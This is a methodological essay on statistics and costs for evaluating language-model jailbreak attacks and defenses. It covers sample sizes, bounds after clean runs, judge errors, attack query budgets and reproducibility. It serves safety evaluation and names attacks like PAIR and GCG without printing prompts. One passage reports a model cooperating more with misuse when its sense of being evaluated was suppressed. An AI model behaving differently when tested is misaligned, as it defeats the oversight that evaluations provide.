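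Anyone using this argument to justify another 200-behavior list should first check the scoring and the success rates. With a yes/no judge and success rates of 50% and 60%, an unpaired test on 200 behaviors per attack has about 52% power. A paired test has about 89% power if the two attacks get different outcomes on 20% of behaviors, which is close to the power Huang and colleagues claim for their own benchmark.

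### A second calculation for defenses

A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. Anyone who tests a defense therefore also needs a set of benign requests, with its own size calculation. Beyer and colleagues argue that researchers should always report the two results together. They also point out that each benign request takes only one response and no attack, so even groups with small budgets can test large sets. XSTest has 250 benign prompts, and CoCoNot, a newer set, has 1,306 similar ones.

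The tolerable difference is usually smaller for refusals of benign requests than for attacks. Suppose a model refuses 5% of benign requests, and its developer would reject a defense that raised this to 8%. By the unpaired formula, detecting that rise takes about 1,060 requests for each version of the model. If the defense adds refusals but never removes any, a paired comparison needs about 260. With the 100 benign requests in JailbreakBench, the smallest rise an unpaired comparison could detect is from 5% to about 17%.

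A claim that a defense improves both rates requires a significant result on both tests. If each test has 80% power and their errors are independent, the chance that both detect a real improvement is only 64%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 89% power in each test, which means about 31% more of both harmful behaviors and benign requests. More often, the developer wants to show only that needless refusals have not gone up much. A nonsignificant result on a small set is poor evidence for that, so the upper end of the interval for the rise is the better figure to report. If it is below 3 points, the developer in the example can accept the defense.

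## Calculate the size needed to claim that failures are rare

A failure here is a response that the judge counts as a success for the attack. A developer may want to claim that a single model almost never fails under an attack, and the test run may contain no failures. The standard margin of error is then zero, so the calculation has to start from the chance that a flawed model would pass the same test by luck.

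### The chance of a clean run

If a model fails on a share $p$ of requests, it handles one randomly drawn request safely with probability $1-p$. Its chance of handling $n$ independent requests without a single failure is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model that fails on 1% of requests therefore has about a 37% chance of a clean run on 100 behaviors. If a 1% failure rate is unacceptable, that clean run is a false certification: a run with no observed failures on a model whose true failure rate is unacceptable. To keep the chance of this below 5%, the evaluator needs

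$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

That gives 299 independent behaviors for a true failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The table applies the same formula to commonly used list sizes. The next part explains its second column, which gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a run with no failures.

| Behaviors | 95% upper limit after a clean run | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 1% | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
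|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 60.5% | 95.1% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13.4% | 81.9% | 98.0% |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | 4.3% | 73.1% | 96.9% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 1.8% | 67.0% | 96.1% |
| 520 (AdvBench) | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |

StrongREJECT is just long enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts would more often than not get through any one list in the table without a failure. Ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many prompts. For ordinary software, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

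### The rule of three

The same equation can start from the number of behaviors and give a limit on the failure rate. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three. After no failures in 100 behaviors, the 95% upper limit is about 3%, and after none in 520 it is 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were any higher than the limit, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance.

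The limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% error rate on the upper side, so its upper end is about 3.7/n, or 3.6% for 100 behaviors. Papers should report which they use.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of operations, and said it holds for more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients, where the older agent caused them in 15 of every 10,000. The rule of three puts the upper limit for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the older agent's known rate, so the clean record does not show that the new agent is as safe.

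Winkler and colleagues think the rule of three is often too pessimistic because it leaves out what people already know. They start from a belief centered on the old agent's risk, update it with the 167 patients, and get a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. That limit is low mostly because of the starting belief, which the rule of three doesn't use. Even supposedly neutral starting beliefs give different limits when there are no failures. With none in 100 behaviors, treating all rates as equally likely gives an upper limit of 2.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9%. A developer who has measured an earlier version of the same model has some basis for an informed starting belief, but a new attack can make that measurement irrelevant.

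The rule is awkward for comparing models. A model with no failures in 100 behaviors has an upper limit of 3%, while one with a single failure in 520 has a limit of 0.9%, so the model with the observed failure looks safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that people who use the rule when there are no failures and another method otherwise will reach incoherent conclusions. It adds that combining several limits compounds their pessimism. On JBB-Behaviors, for example, a run with no failures gives an upper limit of 3% for the whole list but 26% for each category of ten behaviors.

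### When a failure turns up

An evaluator can still claim that failures are rare after seeing one, but she needs to test more behaviors. To put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at 1%, she needs 299 behaviors with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies rather than language models, suggests enlarging the sample only while certification still looks feasible. This saves runs, but it gives the model extra chances to pass, which the evaluator has to allow for. Suppose she tests 299 behaviors and accepts the model if there are no failures. If there is exactly one, she continues to 473 and accepts the model if there are no more. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time, not 5%. She could correct this by splitting the 5% evenly between the two stages in advance, which would raise the first stage to 368 behaviors.

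A test that allows no failures also often rejects models whose true failure rate is below the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing with 299 behaviors. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true rate of about 0.075%. An evaluator who expects a rate closer to the limit should test more behaviors and allow some failures. With about 1,950 behaviors and at most 12 failures allowed, a model with a 1% failure rate passes less than 5% of the time, and one with a 0.5% rate passes about 81% of the time.

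### How far a clean run should change a belief

Kaur asks how much a clean run should change someone's belief that a model is unsafe. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. The failure rates in the paper are assumptions based on published estimates. The calculations are correct, but some of the conclusions need qualification.

The argument compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model fails at an unacceptable rate $p_u$. Under the second, it fails at an acceptable rate $p_s = r p_u$, where Kaur mostly sets $r$ to one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

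$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by $\Lambda_0$ gives the odds after the test. For AdvBench's 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.073, so even odds fall to about 1 to 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, $\Lambda_0$ is 0.77, so even odds fall only to about 1 to 1.3.

To bring $\Lambda_0$ down to a chosen threshold $\tau$, the evaluator needs approximately

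$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{p_u(1-r)}$$

clean trials. If the budget allows at most $N$ trials, the same formula gives the lowest unacceptable rate for which a clean run can be informative enough:

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\tau)}{N(1-r)}.$$

With AdvBench's 520 prompts, a clean run can halve the odds only if the unacceptable rate is above 0.27%. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur gives as an example of the most that is feasible, the rate has to be above about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000. For failures rarer than that, Kaur argues, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

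The costs of the two possible errors determine $\tau$. Let $L$ be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let $O_0$ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are at most $1/L$, so

$$\tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}.$$

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. Claiming that failures are rare then requires 915 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

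These sizes depend heavily on the prior odds. If the developer starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the model is unsafe, the requirement falls from 915 prompts to 478. At 1 to 100, the formula requires no test. A regulator who uses it should therefore set the prior odds herself, or at least not let the developer set them. The sizes also depend on $r$. If a rate of 0.9% counts as acceptable and 1% does not, the requirement rises from 915 prompts to about 4,560.

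Planning for 915 clean prompts is also impractical, because a model with the acceptable failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of producing such a run. Almost every model the test is supposed to approve would fail it. The evaluator can instead allow some failures and still use the likelihood ratio. When $r$ is one half, each failure roughly doubles the ratio, and at a 1% rate it takes about 138 more clean prompts to offset that doubling.

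Kaur claims that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. For 520 prompts and an unacceptable failure rate of 1%, the clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. But at that rate both results favor the safer hypothesis, because an unsafe model would fail about five times in 520 prompts. Kaur notes that one failure counts against the model only when the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%. The clean run is the stronger evidence only when that rate is above about 0.13%, so the rate must be between those two values for a clean run to outweigh a failure that counts against the model.

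### One list can be enough for a bound and too short for a comparison

AdvBench has enough prompts to rule out a failure rate of 1%, but far too few to show that a new model has halved that rate. According to Kaur, that comparison needs 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power in a one-sided test, which is why AdvBench reached only 22.6% power in the simulations mentioned earlier.

Among 520 prompts, the old model would fail about 5 times and the new one about 2 or 3 times, and counts like these overlap a great deal from run to run. Ruling out a 1% rate is easier because the evaluator only has to distinguish an expected count of 5 from an observed count of zero, and the 1% is a fixed number with no sampling error.

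Kaur's 1% is realistic for some recent models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports harmless responses to 98.76% of single-turn requests that violate its usage policy, a failure rate of 1.24%. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives 99.78% for a later model, Opus 4.5, and calls the test saturated. At that failure rate of 0.22%, a run on 520 comparable requests would produce no failures about 32% of the time, and detecting a further halving would take about 16,800 requests per model in an unpaired, one-sided test. These rates are for direct requests, and attacks can raise them considerably.

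### What counts as one trial

All of these formulas need the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of prompts. Near-duplicate behaviors reduce it, and the design effect, covered with the choice of behaviors, corrects for them. Adaptive testing also reduces it. If an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each on the responses to the earlier ones, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and use no information from the first.

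The bound depends heavily on whether campaigns or queries are counted as trials. After one campaign with no success, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 95%, which is too high to be useful. After five, it is 45%. For PAIR's 100 unsuccessful runs against Llama-2, the limit is about 3% per behavior. Someone who counted all 8,800 queries as trials would claim 0.034%.

Drawing several responses per prompt causes similar confusion. According to the Claude 2 model card, which Kaur cites, the model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response. However, Anthropic drew five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card omits how many of those were harmful. The failure rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is therefore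 unknown.

A low limit on the failure rate per request can still allow frequent failures once people make many requests. If the true rate equals the 0.57% limit from an AdvBench run with no failures, the chance of at least one failure in the next 100 independent requests is 44%. For tasks with several steps, it also matters how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a published test in which an AI agent tried each of four successive steps ten times and never succeeded. The paper calculates how many single-step attempts the agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 attempts if every failed attempt sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the steps it has completed.

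Even these figures assume that, in use, an attempt's chance of succeeding against the agent never exceeds the success rates from the test, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test itself provides no way to check this. An attacker who finds something that works will keep using it, so successes tend to cluster.

### Failures that the judge misses

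A clean run means only that the judge recorded no failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to consider how thorough the detection was as well as how many patients took part. For a benchmark, if the judge's sensitivity is known, dividing the limit on the failure rate by that sensitivity corrects for missed failures. If the judge catches 80% of harmful responses, AdvBench's limit after a clean run rises from 0.57% to 0.72%.

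If the judge raises false alarms on 1% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model will have about five apparent failures on AdvBench. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) plans its sample sizes assuming that no false alarms remain after a review of the flagged cases. It notes that without this review, the false-alarm rate would limit how low a violation rate the test could certify, and the samples would have to be much larger. Checking a handful of flagged responses by hand takes little effort compared with running thousands of extra behaviors.

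### Benchmark prompts and real requests

The upper limit can't be assumed to apply to real use, because benchmark prompts are not a random sample of real requests. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with language models. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. This is limited evidence that the benchmarks differ from real attacks, because the collection samples ordinary use and a jailbreak benchmark is supposed to look like misuse. Kaur makes the same point and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use for the comparison instead.

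Whatever the similarity scores are, a limit on the failure rate for the list does not by itself limit the rate in real use. A model could refuse everything on an English list and comply with the same requests in another language. The single-turn tests in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.1 were in English only. To apply the limit to real use, the evaluator has to assume something about how real requests differ from those on the list. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as on the list, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate on the list, so an AdvBench run with no failures gives a limit of 5.7%. If the list leaves out some kind of request, the run gives no limit for that kind.

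A benchmark can also overstate how often a model fails in real use, because most real requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the 0.57% limit applies to those. The limit over all requests is then about 6 in a million, which still allows about 5,700 failures per billion requests. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

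Real requests help show that failures are rare only if they are sampled at random. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on challenging requests from production and from human red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for failures. Such a set is good for finding problems and comparing models, but the failure rate on it isn't the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

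Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic found that suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. Adding more equally recognizable prompts would not correct for this.

### A more discriminating test instead of a longer list

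Improving a test can provide more evidence than lengthening it, because the likelihood ratio depends on how differently unsafe and acceptable models respond. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a testing procedure breaks an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed list of prompts with failure rates of 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones needs about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds by the same factor.

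A high success rate against unsafe models is not enough to make a clean campaign strong evidence of safety. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns of this kind are slightly weaker evidence than one clean campaign of the first kind. The ASR against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which procedure is more informative.

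The evaluator has to measure both rates, for example by running the campaign against a model she knows is vulnerable and one she considers acceptable. This takes more work than the illustration suggests. If the campaign succeeds in 9 of 10 runs against the first and 1 of 10 against the second, the Wilson intervals are 60% to 98% and 2% to 40%. In the least favorable case, where the true rates are 60% and 40%, a clean campaign divides the odds that the tested model is vulnerable by only 1.5. A few dozen calibration runs might still take less work than thousands of prompts, but the evaluator has to budget for them.

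Evaluators can also get more information from each prompt by estimating the chance of a harmful response. A single refusal looks the same whether that chance was one in a hundred or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues estimate it for every prompt, then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the worst prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful as an early warning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for certifying that failures are rare. The method also assumes that the test prompts and later requests come from the same source, and the extrapolation is sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the top ten.

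Another approach is to make failures common, measure their rate, and calculate the original rate from it. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a model to avoid an insecure way of comparing passwords and similar secrets in code. Two thousand responses typically contained no failures either before or after the training, so a direct test of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped. They then pushed the model's word probabilities in the opposite direction to the training until failures were frequent, and extrapolated back to the trained model. An early version of the method used 4,096 responses and came within a factor of about 2.5 of direct measurements that used roughly 87 times as many. For the finished method, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference values.

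The method needs the model's full word probabilities from before and after training, which developers have but outside testers of a closed model usually don't. It also mostly estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt, so a claim about a whole class of harmful requests would still need enough behaviors to represent the class. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the model without altering its probabilities, repeatedly directing more of the sampling toward partly written responses that look likely to end in a failure.

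These methods can also produce misleading zeros. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies failure rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling is infeasible. It reports that one established method, which searches for inputs that trigger a failure, often finds none for the rarest failures and then estimates their rate as zero. Before relying on a zero from any of these methods, an evaluator should try the method on a failure whose low rate she already knows from a large direct test.

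## Work out what each added behavior costs, in money and in reproducibility

The formulas so far give the number of behaviors needed to support a claim, but not the cost of running them. Each added behavior can cost anywhere from about a cent to well over ten dollars, depending on the attack, and that cost affects whether anyone else will repeat the work.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Another group could check the study of 20 detective novels from the first example in three ways. In a replay, the group would send the 60 stored inputs to the same model and check whether the model gives away the same seven endings. In a full rerun, it would start from the 20 plain requests and let the attack write new inputs, which costs about as much as the original study. In a test on a fresh sample, it would pick 20 other novels and see whether it reaches the same conclusion, for instance that this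 attack works better than an older one.

A longer list of behaviors affects each kind of reproducibility differently. It adds almost nothing to the cost of a replay, raises the cost of a full rerun in proportion to the list's length, and makes the conclusion more likely to hold on a fresh sample.

### A cost model

The cost of an evaluation is roughly

$$C = n \times A \times M \times R \times (s + r + j) + H,$$

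where $n$ is the number of behaviors, $A$ the number of attacks, $M$ the number of target models and $R$ the number of repeats. Inside the brackets, $s$ is the cost of searching for a prompt that works, $r$ the cost of the final response and $j$ the cost of judging it. $H$ is the cost of human checks.

Each added behavior therefore costs $A \times M \times R \times (s + r + j)$. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models, so each behavior required 300 attack runs.

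The formula overstates the cost when the evaluator can reuse a search. If the repeats only draw new responses to a finished prompt, she pays for the search once instead of $R$ times. If she finds a prompt on one model and sends it to all the others, she pays once instead of $M$ times. For example, the attack GCG needs access to a model's internals, so Chao and colleagues ran its search on Vicuna and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

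Judging can cost more than everything else combined. *AutoRISE* (2026), which describes an automated search for new attacks, spent 54% to 72% of its total budget on judging because three judge models scored every sample. Many attacks also call helper models, and a count of queries to the target leaves those calls out. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) reports that an attack called PAIR made about 15 of these extra calls per behavior in the first stage of its experiments and 39 in the second. Another attack, TAP, made about 45 and 116. At the second-stage rate, running TAP on 520 behaviors would take about 60,000 extra calls.

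The amount of human checking needed depends less on the length of the list, because its main use is to measure how often the automated judge is wrong, and a fixed sample of responses is enough for that. To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues had three experts each label 200 pairs of jailbreak prompts and responses, for 600 labels in total. They wouldn't have needed more labels for a list five times as long, unless its topics were much harder to judge.

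### The search dominates the bill

Chao and colleagues reported the average number of queries and tokens that each attack used per behavior. A token is a word or part of a word, and model use is usually priced by the token. The counts date from 2024 and come from models that are no longer the first choice for testing, but they still show how widely attacks can differ in the queries and tokens they use. The table multiplies these averages by 100, the number of behaviors in Chao and colleagues' list, and by 520, the number in AdvBench.

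| Attack and target | Per behavior | 100 behaviors | 520 behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with RS on Vicuna | 2 queries, 3,000 tokens | 200 queries, 0.3 million tokens | 1,040 queries, 1.6 million tokens |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 34 queries, 12,000 tokens | 3,400 queries, 1.2 million tokens | 17,680 queries, 6.2 million tokens |
| PAIR on Llama-2 | 88 queries, 29,000 tokens | 8,800 queries, 2.9 million tokens | 45,760 queries, 15 million tokens |
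| Prompt with RS on GPT-4 | about 1,000 queries, 515,000 tokens | 100,000 queries, 52 million tokens | 520,000 queries, 268 million tokens |
| GCG on Vicuna | 256,000 queries, 17 million tokens | 25.6 million queries, 1.7 billion tokens | 133 million queries, 8.8 billion tokens |

GCG used more tokens on a single behavior than PAIR would use on all of AdvBench. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, each added behavior costs 1.2 cents with PAIR on Vicuna and $17 with GCG. Going from 100 behaviors to 520 would therefore add about $5 with PAIR and about $7,100 with GCG. Limiting the number of behaviors saves little money unless a group runs at least one attack as expensive as GCG.

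The 520 column assumes that AdvBench's behaviors are as hard as the ones Chao and colleagues used. They are probably somewhat easier, since PAIR succeeded more often on the 18 that JailbreakBench took from AdvBench. Easier behaviors need fewer queries. The figures for Prompt with RS also exclude the work of preparing the template and starting point that it reuses for every behavior.

Cost also depends on the target. PAIR could make at most 90 queries per behavior in this setup. It averaged 34 on Vicuna, where it often succeeded early, and 88 on Llama-2, where it never succeeded. GCG's allowance of 256,000 is the same for every target. For attacks that stop at the first success, safer models cost more to test, and a developer who budgets from results on a weak model may be able to afford less than half the list she planned.

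*TRACE* (2026) divides the average cost per behavior by the ASR to get the cost per successful jailbreak:

$$\hat c = \frac{n\bar b}{n \cdot \mathrm{ASR}} = \frac{\bar b}{\mathrm{ASR}},$$

where $\bar b$ is the average spent on each behavior. The number of behaviors cancels out. On Vicuna, this gives about 49 queries per success for PAIR and 320,000 for GCG, whatever the length of the list. A longer list does make the estimate more precise, which matters most when successes are rare. GCG succeeded on 3 of 100 behaviors against Llama-2, or once per 8.5 million queries. The Wilson interval for 3 in 100 runs from about 1.0% to 8.5%, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3 million to 25 million.

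### Two price tags from 2026

Some newer methods search for a general way of attacking models and then apply it to many behaviors and targets. *AutoRISE* reports that two such searches cost $115.85 and took about 15 hours in total. Testing each additional model cost $1 to $3. If that cost grew in proportion to the number of behaviors, testing five times as many would cost only $5 to $15 per model.

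The search costs more in *AgenticRed* (2026), at roughly $500 to $1,000 per run. Nearly all of this was for three types of graphics processor, each used for 120 hours over five days, and only about $10 went on queries to a commercial model. *AgenticRed* treats its estimate as an upper bound because other users shared the machines. A university group could pay that once, but could hardly pay it for every model and every revision of a paper.

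Checking that a jailbreak works reliably adds another cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates an attacker's expense as the price of one attempt, times the number of candidate prompts tried before one succeeds, times the number of attempts per candidate. By this account, proving that a prompt works reliably costs more than finding one that works once. A short screening test reduces the expense because most candidates fail it and don't need the full test. Evaluators can also save money by screening, provided that they report the screening rule.

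Groups that can't afford the original search often shorten the search instead of the list of behaviors. Their results then cover as many behaviors as the original but come from a weaker attack. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that sharing a dataset and a judge does not give each attack the same search budget, and that many evaluations keep every method's own search settings. With 3,400 queries in total, PAIR could use an average of 34 on each of 100 behaviors but only 6.5 on each of 520. The longer list would give a more precise success rate, but for a weaker version of the attack than the one the group meant to test.

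### Replays are cheap, but they age

Replaying an attack requires no search, only one response and one verdict per stored prompt. JailbreakBench limits responses to 150 tokens by default, so a replay produces at most 15,000 output tokens for 100 behaviors and 78,000 for 520. The prompts and the judge add to this, but the total is still far below the 17 million tokens of a single GCG search. Cost is therefore not a reason to keep the list of behaviors short if the benchmark only needs to support replay.

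How closely a replay matches depends on whether the model runs locally or through a hosting company. In Chao and colleagues' setup, the only randomness left in local runs came from the graphics processors, and it was usually negligible. The difference of 1 to 3 points between hosted and local runs, mentioned earlier, arose mainly with Vicuna and a safety classifier that they accessed through the hosting company Together AI. They accept both kinds of results but prefer local ones, and their leaderboard records the date and type of each run.

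The judge has to stay the same as well. An open model helps because anyone can keep a copy and use it years later. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 90.3% of cases, and the open model Llama-3-70B agreed on 90.7%. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B because GPT-4 was expensive, could change at any time and gave varying verdicts even with a fixed random seed.

Nobody outside the company that owns a closed target model can keep a copy of it. After Chao and colleagues released their stored prompts, GCG's success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched them. The published results still give 47% for GPT-3.5 and 4% for GPT-4, so the large fall must have been on GPT-3.5. A replay that gives 5% instead of 47% can reflect a change in the model rather than an error in the first measurement, and storing 5,000 prompts instead of 100 would not have prevented the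 drop.

Stored prompts are also weak evidence of how well a new model or defense would resist an attacker who adapts to it. Chao and colleagues note that prompts found on an undefended model give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate against a defended one. Learning more requires paying for a new search, and the cost again depends on the number of behaviors.

### Long lists that nobody runs in full

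Besides the argument about noise discussed earlier, Wahréus and colleagues justify the size of CySecBench by arguing that a short list may happen to overrepresent certain topics or phrasings, while a long and varied one is more balanced. That balance comes from variety, which length alone doesn't provide. They told the model that wrote their prompts to begin every question with "How", "What" or "Which" and every instruction with one of five verbs. A later step reworded the prompts, yet nearly all the examples they print still begin with one of the three question words. Another 12,000 prompts from the same process would cover more cybersecurity terms in much the same style.

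A longer list is also harder to check. CySecBench used inexpensive models to filter 19,512 draft prompts for $8.32, or about 0.04 cents each. A stronger model, o1-preview, improved the prompts noticeably, but running it on 200 of them cost $32.87, or about 16 cents each. The paper extrapolates this to $2,151 for the full set of 12,662 (straight multiplication gives about $2,081) and puts the step off until such models become cheaper. A manual check of 500 prompts from the finished set found 29 that were harmless or made no sense. At that rate, the full set has about 730. One person can read all 100 behaviors in JBB-Behaviors and fix the bad ones, but doing the same for CySecBench is much less realistic.

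The builder pays for a filter once, but judging has to be paid for again with every attack on every model. A judge at 16 cents per response would cost about $16 for 100 behaviors and $2,081 for all of CySecBench each time. Judging two attacks on three models with the full benchmark would cost about $12,500, not including the cost of any search.

People respond by running part of the list, as Wahréus and colleagues did. If two groups each draw 50 behaviors at random from AdvBench, they will have only about five in common, too few for a useful paired comparison with each other's stored results. The ready-made samples that come with CySecBench avoid this problem if everyone uses the same one, but they consist of the first prompts in each category, which may not be a good way to choose a subset.

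Target models are also more likely to change or become unavailable during a longer run. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) selected ten openly available models from Together AI's catalog, but two became unavailable before the evaluation was complete because the company changed its offerings. Downloading the models would have prevented this, but the evaluators would have had to pay for hardware.

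### Short lists and fresh samples

A short list is easy to replay and rerun in full, but conclusions drawn from it often don't hold on a fresh sample. Suppose two attacks have true success rates of 50% and 55%, and an evaluator tests each on its own random sample of 100 behaviors. The standard error of the gap is about 7.05 points, so the 5-point gap is only 0.71 standard errors. Under a normal approximation, she has about a 76% chance of ranking the attacks correctly. With 520 behaviors per attack, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the chance rises to about 95%.

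A second group that draws new samples of the same size has the same chance of correctly identifying the better attack. The table also gives the chance that the two groups agree, whether or not they are right. The last column is for one evaluator who runs both attacks on the same behaviors and gets different outcomes on 20% of them. Ties count as half right.

| Behaviors | Correct ranking, separate samples | Two groups agree, separate samples | Correct ranking, same behaviors |
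|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69% | 57% | 79% |
| 100 | 76% | 64% | 87% |
| 200 | 84% | 73% | 94% |
| 400 | 92% | 86% | 99% |
| 520 | 95% | 90% | over 99% |

With 50 behaviors per attack, two careful groups would disagree about which attack is better 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from tossing coins, even if both published stored prompts that replay perfectly.

Getting the order right is also easier than showing that the difference is real. With separate samples of 520, the evaluator has only about a 37% chance of getting a significant result when the gap is 5 points. If two groups both get the order right but only one gets a significant result, readers may think the two papers contradict each other.

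For PAIR on Vicuna, going from 100 to 520 behaviors costs about $10 for both samples together, at the assumed token price. Few groups could justify a list of 100 for that comparison on grounds of cost. With GCG, the same step costs over $14,000, and running the attacks on the same behaviors is a far cheaper way to improve the odds.

### Thirty attacks rebuilt from their papers

Fang and colleagues built a system of AI agents that reads a paper about an attack and writes code for it, which took 28 minutes per attack on average. They then reran 30 attacks in full, matching the conditions in each original paper as closely as possible, including the dataset, the target model and usually the judge. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 points higher than the published ones.

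That average makes the agreement look closer than it is, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The individual gaps ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. Their average size was 5.7 points, and six of the 30 attacks had gaps of more than 10. The procedure also biased the rates upward. When a reproduction came out more than 10 points too low, a second agent looked for mistakes and tried to fix them, but reproductions that came out too high got no such check. Six attacks went through this extra pass, and without it the overall average would have been one to two points below the published rates.

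List length may account for part of the scatter. Seventeen of the 30 reproduced rates are multiples of 2%, which is what lists of 50 behaviors would produce. If each published and reproduced rate came from its own random sample of 50 behaviors, sampling error alone would create an average gap of about 5 points. The reruns probably shared many behaviors with the originals, so the actual effect should be smaller. Even so, a rerun on 50 behaviors can't distinguish a faithful copy from one that is 5 points off, though it can expose badly broken code.

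Missing code can change results much more than sampling error does. For five of the attacks, Fang and colleagues also ran their system with only the paper, not the original code. The average success rate was 66.5%, compared with 86.3% with the code and 77.0% in the papers. Removing the code lowered the rate by about 5 points for the simplest attacks and nearly 49 for the most complicated one. They chose these five partly because the reproductions with code had beaten the published rates by the most, so the average effect across all attacks is probably smaller. Even so, a group that wants others to repeat its work would often do better to publish its code than to double its number of behaviors.

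Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models with AdvBench and a single judge. The attacks had an average ASR of 29.5% against GPT-5.1, but six never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 15 attacks never succeeded and one succeeded 82% of the time. A study that sampled two or three of these attacks could reach very different conclusions about either model depending on which ones it used, and adding behaviors would only have made its conclusion look more certain.

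### A benchmark that runs on stored prompts

In October 2026, the industry consortium MLCommons published version 1.0 of the benchmark that Maple and colleagues describe. It has 264 behaviors, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. The team implemented 12 attacks and reported results for 11 of them on eight open models. Each model gets every behavior both as a plain request and in attacked form, and the main result is how much the rate of unsafe responses rises under attack.

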